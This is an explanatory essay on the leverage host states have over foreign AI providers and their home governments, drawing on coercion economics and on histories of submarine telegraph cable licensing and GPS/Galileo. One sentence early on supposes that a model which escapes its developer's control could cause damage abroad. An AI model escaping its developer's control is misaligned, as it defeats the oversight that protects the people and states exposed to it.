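# What leverage other states hold when one foreign firm controls a critical AI service

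## Who can put pressure on whom: host state, provider and home state

States have relied on foreign-controlled services since the first submarine telegraph cables. Later examples include satellite navigation, card payments, telecom equipment, cloud software, satellite internet and now artificial intelligence. A ministry, hospital or bank that builds its work around an AI model depends on a firm whose offices, computers and regulators may all be in another country. The firm can change or withdraw the service, and the government of the country where it is headquartered can order it to do so. Economists and political scientists study such dependence under names like economic statecraft and geoeconomics, and mostly examine what a powerful state can do to a dependent one. Few states host the headquarters of a firm that builds frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general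 capability at a given time. AI safety therefore raises the opposite question of whether the other states can change how safely such a firm behaves.

The provider is the firm that runs the service. The home state has direct legal authority over the provider, usually because the firm has its headquarters there. A host state is any other state whose people, firms or government use the service. When Italians use ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider, the United States is the home state and Italy is a host. A country can be the home state for one product or service and a host for another. When American chipmakers buy machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the Netherlands is the home state and the United States is a host.

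### What a host state would want to change

Safety behaviour means what a developer does to limit harm. This includes testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, reporting incidents, and protecting the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). It also includes how much restraint the developer shows in what it trains, how it uses models internally and when it releases them.

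A host state can observe only part of what a provider does. Its officials can test the model its residents use, but the provider secures the model's weights and uses its models internally at sites mostly in the home state. Banning a faulty payment system ends a country's exposure to the fault, but banning an AI model does not end all exposure, because a model that is stolen or escapes its developer's control can do damage in a country that never bought access. Host states therefore have reason to care about conduct that they may not be able to influence by restricting sales.

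### Leverage as a comparison of losses

Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by credibly threatening a loss or offering a gain. How much leverage a party has depends on both sides' outside options, meaning what each would be left with if the relationship ended.

The modern account starts with the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The same trade between a large and a small country may be a small share of the large country's commerce and perhaps half of the small one's. The small country would suffer more if the trade stopped, so it has reason to give way beforehand. Hirschman called this the "influence effect", which the economist Barry Eichengreen explains as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. According to Eichengreen, the book "sank like a stone"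 on publication; interest in it revived only recently.

A calculation shows how steeply such a loss can rise. Suppose a user buys from several suppliers whose services can partly stand in for one another. Economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, e: the higher it is, the less the user minds switching. In the standard constant-elasticity model, the user's effective cost is

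P = (a₁p₁^(1−e) + a₂p₂^(1−e) + …)^(1/(1−e)),

where p is each supplier's price and a the weight the user gives it. Each supplier's share of spending equals its own term divided by the whole sum. Strike out suppliers with a combined share s, and the sum shrinks to (1−s) of its former size. The effective cost then rises by a factor of (1−s)^(−1/(e−1)).

With e at 3, losing foreign suppliers that take 95% of a country's spending multiplies its cost by about 4.5. If they take 80%, the factor is 2.2. Reducing reliance on foreign suppliers from 95% to 80% therefore halves the cost a country would face after a cut-off.

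| Elasticity e | Cost factor, 95% lost | 85% lost | 80% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 47 | 11 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The value 3 is only an illustration. The other two rows come from Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026). *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* uses 1.78 for financial services and 6 for other goods and services. It defines a dominant state's power as the gap between what a foreign firm or government earns with access to that state's inputs and what it earns without them. That gap limits what the dominant state can demand, since a target will refuse any demand that costs more than losing access. The formula above is one part of the paper's full measure, which also accounts for how well domestic substitutes can replace the input and how much the input matters to the rest of the economy.

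Clayton and colleagues mainly find that power grows disproportionately as control nears 100%. They conclude that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. This is encouraging for host states, but the analysis has a limitation that matters a great deal for AI. It lets users rearrange all their purchases after a cut-off, and Clayton and colleagues say they are not measuring very short-run effects. A hospital that loses a model overnight has no time to rearrange its purchases, so the table understates the effects in the first weeks.

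A host state's threat to ban a provider works only if complying would cost the provider less than leaving. Suppose a firm earns 3% of its worldwide revenue in one country, whose government proposes a safety rule and threatens to ban the firm if it refuses. If compliance costs 1% of worldwide revenue, the firm complies, because leaving would cost it three times as much. If compliance costs 5%, it leaves. The most the government can make the firm spend on compliance is somewhat below 3%, because a firm that leaves also saves the expense of serving those customers. The limit is lower still if the firm expects other governments to copy the rule, because giving way would then cost it more than compliance in this one country.

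A rule that affects only local sales can hardly cost the firm more than those sales are worth. Rules that change what the firm does everywhere, for instance by delaying a training run or holding back a release, cost it more. These rules also matter most for safety, and a host state that provides 3% of the firm's revenue cannot make the firm accept them on its own.

The two examples are connected because a government that bans a provider cuts off its own people. If that provider and other firms from its home state supply 95% of the country's AI services and would leave together, the factor of 4.5 measures both the country's exposure and the harm it would do itself by carrying out the threat. Providers can calculate this too, so a threat that would hurt the host more than the firm is not very credible. These calculations do not settle every dispute, because the weaker side may care far more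 about the issue and accept a larger loss.

### Hubs, sunk investments and large markets

Hirschman dealt with trade between pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) applies the argument to networks. Financial and communication networks tend to grow hubs, partly because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are and because a centralised system is cheaper to run. A state with authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design in which a few central observers can watch everyone else. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise their use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

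A state with the hub on its territory can use it as leverage only if it also has laws and agencies through which to give orders. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could oblige internet companies to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. Export control law filled that gap for frontier AI in June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive led to two Anthropic models becoming unavailable worldwide. Hendrix reported the directive in *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (2026), and Rasser put the shutdown at 18 days in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

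Users can leave an AI model more easily than a payment network. A bank gains little by leaving a payment network while the banks it deals with stay, but a hospital can change models on its own. The quality gap between its current model and the next best discourages switching, as do the software and habits it has built around the current one. If the quality gap closes, most of the chokepoint effect disappears. The panopticon effect may last longer, because users type details of their business into the service and the home state may have legal means to demand the records.

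*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes Farrell and Newman for explaining a target's response by its position in the network and leaving out its internal politics. This omission matters when studying host states. A government may defy a stronger party because its voters reward defiance or because its courts leave it no choice, and neither reason would appear on a map of the network.

Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, gave a more hopeful account of host states' bargaining power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). His "obsolescing bargain" explains why a mining or oil company gets good terms on arrival and worse ones later. Before the company invests, the host wants its capital and the company can go elsewhere. After it has built a mine, it cannot take the mine elsewhere. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political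 Bargaining Model*, say the company's assets become "hostages", at which point the government adds conditions.

Vernon's mechanism does not apply when an AI developer serves a country over the internet without sinking any investment there. Some Europeans hope to gain leverage by offering American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks to build data centres in Europe. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the plan as a recipe for "further capture". Caffarra has a point, because a government that seizes a building full of chips does not also get the next model or the people who would train it. The host's own firms also sink investments into building their systems around the foreign provider, so the bargain can shift in the provider's favour over time.

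The legal scholar Anu Bradford looks to the size of the market instead. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, explained how the European Union sets rules for much of global commerce without treaties and without asking other governments. Companies that want European customers adopt European standards, and many then apply the same standards everywhere because running two systems costs more. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions:

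- The jurisdiction has a large and fairly homogeneous consumer market, too valuable for most global companies to give up.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to turn market size into enforceable rules.
- It has the political will to write strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay put, whereas capital can go elsewhere.
- The company finds it better not to divide its conduct by market. The reason may be legal (no company can complete a global merger in one country and not in another), technical (separating the service by country is too hard) or economic (separate versions forfeit economies of scale).

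In Bradford's view, the EU was then the only jurisdiction that met all five conditions, and the fifth, that a firm cannot easily vary its products or conduct by market, explains most of the EU's influence abroad. This condition applies to some AI safety measures more than others. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so if European rules change how it trains or tests the model, everyone gets the change. But a firm can file reports with a regulator in Brussels and nowhere else. Safeguards fall in between, since a provider can set filters by country if it thinks that is worth the effort.

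Bradford's theory fits AI poorly in two ways. It assumes that few global companies can afford to stay out of the European market, but an AI developer can release a model in Europe months late or sell an older one there. The theory also relies on conditions attached to sales, which don't reach a developer's strongest model if the developer keeps it for its own researchers. To influence that use, a host state would have to tie permission to sell the firm's other products to how it handles the unreleased model, which is a far more ambitious demand.

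### The levers

From all this one can draw up a list of what a host state has to work with.

- Market access. The host sets conditions for selling on its territory and can fine, suspend or ban a provider that breaks them. The threat weighs most on a firm with large local revenue and costs the host whatever its own users lose.
- Assets and staff on the territory. Offices, bank accounts, data centres and employees give a court something to seize or someone to summon. A provider that works entirely from abroad offers neither.
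- Inspection. The host demands to examine the product, or the records of its testing, before admitting it. This yields knowledge, and a change in conduct follows only if the host can do something with what it learns.
- Public purchasing. A government is a customer as well as a regulator, and can write safety terms into its contracts. Its budget limits how much a provider will concede for them.
- Alternatives. Domestic or third-country suppliers lower s in the cost formula and so make every other threat more credible. They do not make the original provider any safer, and a host that moves to a less careful developer has bought independence at the expense of safety.
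- Upstream inputs. AI developers depend on suppliers too. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits on advanced chips, as the blogger Philipp Dubach, in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, notes. At this end of the chain, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of its supply chains, the holder of power may be a country with a near-monopoly over refining, and it acts through export licences instead of prices. Very few host states have such a lever. It is also slow, since withholding machines affects future chips and leaves the ones already in data centres running.
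- Influence on the home state. The host can offer or withhold things the home government wants, such as trade concessions or military cooperation, in return for better rules at home.

*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines whether a strong state should press a foreign firm or the firm's government. Pressing firms directly is efficient when the demand is a small burden on the firm and worth much to the state. Pressing the government gives up some of that advantage, but a government can influence firms over which the outside state has little direct hold. Applied to a host state, this reasoning suggests pressing developers for useful things they can easily provide, such as incident reports, and going to the home state about the training and internal use of models that the host never sees.

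The home state may have its own reasons to listen to other states. In the formal model of Clayton and colleagues, a dominant state keeps more power if it commits to limiting its coercion, because other countries then put less effort into reducing their dependence on it. This reasoning applies only if those countries could reduce their dependence.

### Several firms under one government

Control of a critical AI service by a single foreign firm is an extreme case that today's market has not reached. Several American companies lead, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models lies mainly with the frontier labs, and he describes the wider race as one between the United States and China.

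Competition among AI firms gives a host state more leverage over each of them. Suppose three American firms hold 40%, 30% and 25% of a country's spending on AI, and e is again 3. If the largest leaves, the country's effective cost rises by 29%. That increase is manageable, so the government can credibly threaten to expel the firm. The firm would lose its customers to the two competitors and might never win them back.

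An order from Washington is different because all three firms must obey it. Together they hold 95%, so the cost rises 4.5-fold, as it would if they were one company. Competition among firms subject to the same government does not protect a host from that government.

A host state's protection against a cut-off has to come from suppliers the home state cannot control. Few countries can build their own. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, though several together can preserve some choice. Chinese models are already available. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, they reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot restrict them. A host that uses them also becomes exposed to pressure from China, but much less than to pressure from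 the United States. If Chinese suppliers rose to 15% of the country's spending and American ones fell to 85%, an American cut-off would raise its costs 2.6-fold instead of 4.5-fold, while a Chinese one would raise them by about 8%.

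## Submarine telegraph cables, 1866 to 1922: landing licences and cut wires

Lasting telegraph service between Europe and North America began in 1866, when two undersea cables joined Ireland to Newfoundland. An earlier cable, from 1858, had failed within weeks. Governments, newspapers, shippers and banks soon depended on undersea cables for news that could not wait for a steamer, and most of the companies that ran the long cables were British.

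### How British firms came to own the cables

Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, attribute Britain's near monopoly on cables in the late nineteenth century to its more advanced industry, its wealthier capital market, and a merchant fleet and empire that supplied customers. By one count from around 1890, private companies, mostly British, owned about 107,500 of the world's 120,000 nautical miles of cable. Governments owned more cables, 798 to the companies' 247, but they had wired the short crossings and left the oceans to private firms, so their cables averaged 16 nautical miles and the companies' averaged 435.

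American, German and French companies began to compete on the North Atlantic after the 1880s. Elsewhere, the British group Eastern and Associated remained dominant until the 1920s. Its core was the Eastern Telegraph Company, which *Wired Empire* traces to an 1872 merger of regional cable firms.

Exclusive concessions helped keep rivals out. In March 1870 Brazil gave a British company, later called the Western Telegraph Company, the sole right for sixty years to land cables from the north anywhere on its coast. The American company Western Union afterwards obtained its own Brazilian concession but abandoned it, because its cable would have had to pass messages to the Brazilian government's land lines. Those lines could not compete with the British cables between the coastal cities, so Western Union could have won only the traffic of the town where its cable landed. Brazil had controlled landing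 rights that the British company needed, but it gave away most of that bargaining power in the 1870 concession.

### Why a cable needs a shore

A cable company could not serve a country from abroad, as a website can, because its cable had to come ashore and join the land lines. By European custom a state's jurisdiction reached about three miles out to sea, so every cable had to cross water where the host state's law applied. The ships that laid cables were large and slow, and could hardly work unnoticed. A government could therefore set almost any condition on landing and enforce it with a few warships.

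A country could refuse a landing licence without much harm to itself only if it already had another cable. Its people then kept that cable but went without a second one and the lower prices it might have brought.

### The French cable of 1869

The United States faced a foreign monopoly when the Société du Câble Transatlantique Français set out to lay a cable from Brest to Massachusetts by way of the French island of St. Pierre, near Newfoundland. *The Reconstruction of Federalism* (Swett, 2022) traces the dispute through diplomatic letters and congressional records. The banker Émile d'Erlanger and the news agent Julius Reuter led the company, which was French mainly in name because it was based in London and had an English charter. The French government had given it a twenty-year monopoly on telegraphy between France and the United States, which shut American firms out of the route.

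No American law covered foreign cables. Early in 1869 the Senate passed a bill to bar any cable from a country that refused similar landing privileges to American companies, but it reached the House a day before the session closed and did not pass. Massachusetts wanted the French cable, so on 30 March its legislature chartered an American company to run a short cable from the town of Duxbury past the three-mile line and splice it to the French one in international waters. Technically, no foreign cable would then enter the country.

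On 10 July Hamilton Fish, President Ulysses Grant's secretary of state, wrote to the French and British envoys that the federal government alone decided whether a cable from abroad could land, and on what terms. Fish objected to the monopoly in the company's French concession and to France's claim of a right to inspect every message. The company's agents agreed to follow the conditions in the Senate bill and any rules Congress later made, and promised to do their utmost to get the French government to revise the concession. The cable came ashore at Duxbury on 27 July.

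The United States let the company land its cable on a promise, and the company still had its monopoly when Congress met in December. But the permission was provisional, and the company now had an expensive cable on an American beach. It probably had more to lose after landing than before, as Vernon's mining companies did once they had dug the mine. France rescinded the exclusive rights in March 1870, and Fish gave the cable unqualified approval in June. American diplomats in Paris had also been pressing the French government, so the threat to the company does not fully explain the outcome.

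Washington made no progress on the inspection of messages. In a December 1870 report, a House committee recognised that the United States could not retaliate by reading French messages, because such surveillance was inconsistent with American institutions. That left the government with a "right … of asking". The hoped-for competition did not last either. By 1871 the French company had joined a cartel of cable firms that set prices and shared profits, and in 1873 the Anglo-American Telegraph Company bought it. Grant responded in 1875 by telling Congress that the executive would admit new cables only if their owners could not merge with other lines and the country at the far end let American cables land. Congress passed no general law, so the policy depended on the president.

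### August 1914

A government that controlled where cables landed had power over messages as well as companies, and British officials had prepared to use it. The Board of Trade's licence to Western Union contained an emergency clause that a Secretary of State could invoke when he thought it expedient for the public service. In May 1898, during the Spanish-American War, a Spanish warship put into Bridgetown, Barbados. Britain was neutral, but the governor invoked a section of a telegraph company's 1890 act and imposed censorship. British officials of the period also asked whether a country at war could lawfully cut a cable between two neutral countries, and whether it could do so on the high seas.

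Britain declared war on Germany late on 4 August 1914. Within hours a British cable ship dredged up and cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany was left with radio, which anyone could overhear, and with cables belonging to neutral countries, many of which ran through British stations where censors read the traffic. Britain used both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe, cutting an adversary off from a network (the chokepoint) and reading the traffic that passes through it (the panopticon).

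In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent his envoy in Mexico a proposal for an alliance against the United States. The coded telegram travelled to Washington over the American government's own diplomatic line, which President Woodrow Wilson had let Germany use for peace talks. That line passed through Britain. British naval codebreakers read the telegram and passed its contents to Washington, and newspapers printed it on 1 March. The United States entered the war on 6 April, though German submarine attacks on shipping mattered at least as much in that decision.

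Landing licences gave Germany no way to stop Britain from cutting German cables in August 1914. Refusing a licence puts pressure on a company that wants customers, but the British government was willing to lose all its trade with Germany. The cutting also took place at sea, where Britain did not need German consent. Neutral countries could have closed the British cable stations on their soil, but doing so would have cut them off from much of the world.

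Germany could delay Britain's takeover of its Atlantic cables only by force. According to *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, an encyclopaedia article from the early 1920s, German submarines kept the British from working on the cables for some fourteen months. In 1917 the cable ship *Colonia* diverted them to Halifax, Canada, and Penzance, Cornwall, so that they carried British traffic.

Britain had meanwhile paid to avoid depending on anyone else. Its "All Red" system, named after the colour of the empire on maps, landed only on British territory. The Pacific section therefore needed a single span of about 6,500 kilometres from Vancouver Island to Fanning Island, which the *Colonia* laid in 1902 for a board representing the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments. A stop in Hawaii would have shortened the span, but Hawaii was American. The Post Office and the big cable companies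 had opposed the Pacific scheme and later opposed an all-British Atlantic cable too, but by 1921 the Post Office was running the Atlantic section. The route cost public money that a purely commercial line would not have needed, and only a state with islands in every ocean could have built it.

### Miami, 1920 to 1922

The war left Americans suspicious of British cables. In July 1920 Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby told President Wilson that American businesses in the Western Telegraph Company's territory had complained that messages arrived late and that someone had revealed their contents "to promote British interests at the expense of American". The company could also make rival routes expensive. According to an American dispatch in State Department files, when Brazil was about to make the company accept messages for the United States that would travel over a competitor's lines, it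 negotiated a flat charge of three francs a word for its part of the journey.

Western Union now proposed to lay a cable from Miami Beach to Barbados, while this British company would lay one from Barbados to Brazil. Brazil had authorised the northern cable in 1917 "without monopoly" (Morgan 1917, *The Ambassador in Brazil (Morgan) to the Secretary of State*), but the company kept its exclusive rights between Brazilian ports. Acting Secretary of State Norman Davis later testified that the president had refused the landing because the new line would connect with the company's monopoly.

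The *Colonia*, chartered by Western Union, left London on 15 July with 7,322 tons of cable. At Hampton Roads, Virginia, a Western Union representative told the captain that there was no landing licence, but the ship sailed for Miami anyway. *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an account by PK Porthcurno, a telegraph museum in Cornwall, describes the confrontation using the ship's records. The Navy sent four destroyers. On 6 August two American admirals and the British vice-consul went aboard, and the captain learned that the Navy could use force if necessary. He anchored outside territorial waters. The British government also wanted to avoid a fight. Its embassy had radioed the ship to stop, and the U.S. State Department's *Refusal by the United States Government to grant the Western Union Telegraph* lists documents on British efforts to deter British cable ships.

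The Navy's authority ended at the three-mile line, as one of the admirals conceded. So the *Colonia* left the end of the cable on a buoy just beyond it and laid the rest towards Barbados. Western Union then proposed to splice one of its three existing cables between Key West and Cuba into the unfinished line and relay Brazilian messages through the West Indies. The president revoked the permit for one of the three cables. The Navy also stopped Western Union from running a local cable between Miami and Miami Beach, although the company said it needed that line whatever happened to the Barbados cable.

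The US government had warships to stop Western Union from landing a cable, but no statute authorising it to do so. It asked a federal court in New York to forbid the landing and lost. On 10 March 1921 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co*. The judges found no settled practice that gave the president such a power without Congress, and they were inclined to think that Western Union had a right to land the cable under an older telegraph law. They ruled quickly so that the Supreme Court could take the case before its recess.

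Congress legislated while the case was still before the Supreme Court, as the international lawyer George Grafton Wilson noted in *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States* (1922). According to *Foreign Cables*, a press report of May 1921, the new Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, told a House committee that the litigation had created an emergency. The president signed the bill on 27 May. Wilson regarded the statute as confirming long practice, a more favourable view of that practice than the appeals court's.

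U.S. Congress' *An Act Relating to the landing and operation of submarine cables* (1921), now usually called the Cable Landing License Act, requires a written presidential licence to land or operate any cable between the United States and a foreign country. After notice and a hearing the president may withhold or revoke a licence on any of these grounds:

- to help secure landing or operating rights for cables abroad;
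- to maintain the rights or interests of the United States or its citizens in foreign countries;
- to promote the security of the United States.

The president may also attach terms to keep rates and service reasonable, but may not grant exclusive rights. Courts can order an unlicensed cable removed, and offenders face a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both. Because the Act covers operation as well as landing, the government keeps its leverage over a company after the cable is in place. In 1869, Grant kept that leverage only by making his permission provisional.

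According to the diplomatic telegrams, the Miami cable's landing licence depended on a bargain, although PK Porthcurno credits the courts with getting the cable ashore in the end. The British company held exclusive rights on South America's east coast, and an American firm, All-America, held them on the west coast. Both agreed to give up their rights, but these rested on contracts with South American governments, and the British waiver would take effect only when all the governments concerned had accepted both waivers. In July 1922, Hughes wrote in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)* that the Miami licence was now waiting only on Argentina. On 11 August, Riddle (1922) reported in *The Ambassador in Argentina (Riddle) to the Secretary of State* that, according to the Argentine foreign minister, the old contract no longer prevented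 an American company from receiving equal privileges.

The deal had taken two years and required an American company to surrender its own monopoly. Hughes's telegram also shows how easily one dispute spilled into another. Britain was opposing American cable stations in the Azores. Hughes insisted that this had no connection with Miami, but in the same message he instructed the ambassador to tell the British government that Washington "cannot fail to be influenced" by its attitude on the Azores.

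### Cable licences today

The 1921 Act is still in force in 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now holds the president's licensing power under an executive order reproduced in the FCC's *Title 47*, but it needs the Secretary of State's approval to grant or revoke a licence. In August 2025 the Commission adopted rules that set security requirements for cable operators and presume against granting licences to certain applicants controlled by foreign adversaries, which include China. The 1921 dispute was mainly about reciprocity and monopoly, but regulators now rely mostly on the Act's third ground, national security.

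## GPS and the decision to build alternatives, 1983 to 2020

Unlike a telegraph cable, a satellite signal crosses borders without coming ashore, so satellite navigation has no equivalent of the landing licence. The United States government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and its military runs it, so the provider and the home state are the same party. The government promised civilians free use of the signal in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. By the late 1990s, ships, surveyors and telephone networks around the world relied on it.

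### How GPS works, and how Washington blurred it

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver notes how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. A cheap clock is far from perfect, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown. For each satellite i,

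ρᵢ = √((x−xᵢ)² + (y−yᵢ)² + (z−zᵢ)²) + c·b,

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for x, y, z and b.

According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers expected the encrypted military code to be accurate to 10 metres and the open code to 100. The open code turned out to be much more accurate, so the Pentagon added a deliberate error called Selective Availability. It made the satellites' clock signals wander in a way that only receivers with military keys could correct. A clock error of a tenth of a microsecond changes a measured distance by 30 metres.

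On President Bill Clinton's orders, the satellites stopped adding the deliberate error shortly after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that at a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95% of positions fell within a radius of 45.0 metres on 1 May and 6.3 metres on 3 May. The station had a good receiver. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* gave the government's more cautious forecast for ordinary users, an improvement from 100 metres to 20.

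### A free signal leaves nothing to bargain with

A GPS receiver picks up signals but sends none. Its owner has no contract with the US government and pays it nothing, so a host state has no payment to withhold or licence to revoke. It could ban receivers, but that would hurt its own pilots and surveyors, while the only Americans harmed would be the firms that make the equipment.

Foreign users of GPS depend on American promises. The United States Code's *Global Positioning System* (2010) requires the Secretary of Defense to provide the civilian service worldwide without direct fees. Congress can amend that law, and the same section also requires the Secretary to develop ways to deny GPS to enemies in a particular area. In 2007 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, that it expected to give at least six years' notice before ending the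 service. The letter, reproduced in Scoop's *ICAO Acknowledges U.S. Offer Continuing GPS Services* (2008), made the pledge subject to funding and described its contents as "political commitments" offered "in lieu of an agreement".

Pressure to end Selective Availability came largely from inside the United States. A 1996 law barred the Pentagon from using it after 1 May of that year unless it gave Congress a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces by other means. The Coast Guard was also helping civilians get round it. Its fixed receivers, placed at known locations, measured the error and radioed corrections to nearby users, which brought accuracy to between one and three metres. The military was turning to regional denial, which *Selective Availability*, the government's account, presents as the replacement for blurring the signal everywhere.

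Foreign governments had also asked for the change. In 1998 American negotiators told the European Commission that, if Europe adopted GPS as its standard, they would consider ending Selective Availability and promising free access and a notice period. Europe declined, but the United States ended Selective Availability anyway. It may have hoped to weaken the case for a European rival, but it also had sufficient domestic reasons. In 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature.

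### Kargil and the Taiwan Strait

Two stories about American cut-offs circulate widely, and neither has good evidence behind it.

One claim is that the United States denied India GPS during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, and that India built its own system as a result. Lele (2016), an Indian defence analyst, found no official information about such a denial in the open record, only a few media references. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a 2014 Indian newspaper article and qualifies the claim with "reportedly".

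The story also misdescribes GPS. According to ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026), the Americans refused access that would have revealed where the Pakistani army was. GPS could not have revealed this, because a receiver works out only its own position. If Washington did refuse something, it was more likely satellite photographs or the encrypted GPS service, which *Global Navigation Satellite Systems* (2015) explains was open only to American and allied governments. Washington also could not have aimed Selective Availability at India, because it affected the whole world at once.

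India launched the first satellite of its regional system, NavIC, in July 2013. The 1999 Kargil war may have been one motive, but fourteen years is a long time for a direct response. ThePrint reported that, according to figures a minister gave parliament, only four of eleven satellites could still provide positioning.

The second story concerns the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, quotes an unnamed retired Chinese officer as saying that the first missile hit its target and the army then lost track of the next two. The officer blamed an American denial of GPS and said the humiliation led China to build BeiDou 2, the second generation of its own satellite navigation system. The article wrongly attributes the crisis to a "state-to-state" formula that Taiwan's president,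 Lee Teng-hui, put forward only in 1999.

The U.S. State Department's *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (2002) contradicts both stories. The department acknowledged plans for denying GPS to adversaries in areas of conflict, "but to date this has never been done". It was not a neutral source, since it was then trying to talk Europe out of a rival system. But switching off GPS over the Taiwan Strait would also have affected ships and airliners in some of the world's busiest waters, which would have been hard to hide. A jammer near the missiles' path could have worked more discreetly, and no public evidence settles the matter. China had already begun its first BeiDou system in 1994, so the crisis can at most have sped up a more ambitious version.

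### The quarrel over Galileo

Europe first asked for a share of GPS. In three rounds of talks in 1998, the Americans ruled out joint ownership or a full European role in controlling the satellites, mainly for military reasons. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) then proposed an independent system that would work alongside GPS. The Commission worried about safety-critical services being outside European control, and about a monopolist that might one day start charging. Its case did not depend on GPS having been cut off in the past.

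European governments hesitated to pay for Galileo, and American objections reached them just as they were about to decide. In a letter dated 1 December 2001, Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, asked NATO defence ministers to raise his concerns with their transport ministers before an EU meeting on 7 December. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes from the Belgian copy, and Hansard (2002) records a British minister confirming that Britain received one too. The transport ministers failed to agree, and an EU summit postponed the decision until March. Several governments had doubts of their own, so the letter may have made little difference.

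Wolfowitz objected to Galileo's planned radio frequencies. The United States was planning a new encrypted military signal, the M-code, set apart from the civilian signals so that American forces could jam those signals in a war zone and still navigate. Galileo's encrypted service for governments, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), would use some of the same frequencies as the M-code. Jamming the PRS would therefore also jam the M-code, so an enemy with PRS receivers would be safe from American jamming.

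Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002) reproduces the Commission's reply. The Commission argued that no state owned the frequencies and that the rules of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio spectrum, let Galileo share them if it did not disturb GPS. Times Higher Education's *Green light for Galileo draws cautious American reaction* reports that European engineers put the interference below 0.2 decibels, or about 5% in power. This addressed only half of the American complaint, because Washington also wanted to be able to jam one signal without losing the other. On that point the Commission could only promise that encryption and vetting would keep the PRS out of the wrong hands.

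The Commission also observed in its note that the Americans were avoiding further talks until they knew whether Galileo would go ahead. It had a motive to say so, since it was urging governments to approve the project, but later events support its account. On 7 March 2002 the State Department still saw "no compelling need" for Galileo. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported that France's president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned it. On 26 March the transport ministers approved nearly $450 million, according to ENR's *New System Likely Following Vote* (2002). European countries had applied to the ITU for frequencies in February 2001, which gave them five years to launch a satellite or lose the claim.

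After the vote, Washington had to treat the overlap as likely. It pressed its allies one by one. In a January 2003 letter published by Scoop, Canada promised to keep urging the Commission to choose other frequencies. That July, according to a cable also on Scoop, Americans told an Italian diplomat that an overlap would cost lives in a war, and the diplomat replied that a technical solution existed. By January 2004 the tone had changed, and the U.S. State Department's *U.S., EU Working on Global Positioning Systems Agreement* (2004) welcomed "an historic opportunity to create independent, cooperative systems".

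### The bargain of June 2004

The two sides signed their agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. Its annex, in EUR-Lex's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011), shows how the engineers settled the overlap. It uses the shorthand BOC(n, m) for a type of signal that puts most of its power into two humps, one on either side of a central frequency. The number n is the distance from the centre to each hump's peak, and m is the distance from the peak to the hump's edge, both in units of 1.023 megahertz.

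| Signal | Type | Peak, MHz from centre | Main hump, MHz from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS M-code | BOC(10, 5) | 10.2 | 5.1 to 15.3 |
| Galileo PRS | BOC(15, 2.5) | 15.3 | 12.8 to 17.9 |
| Common civilian signal | BOC(1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 to 2.0 |

The PRS signal is strongest at almost exactly the frequency where the main part of the M-code signal fades out. The two overlap only at their weak edges, so American forces can jam most of the PRS and keep most of their own signal.

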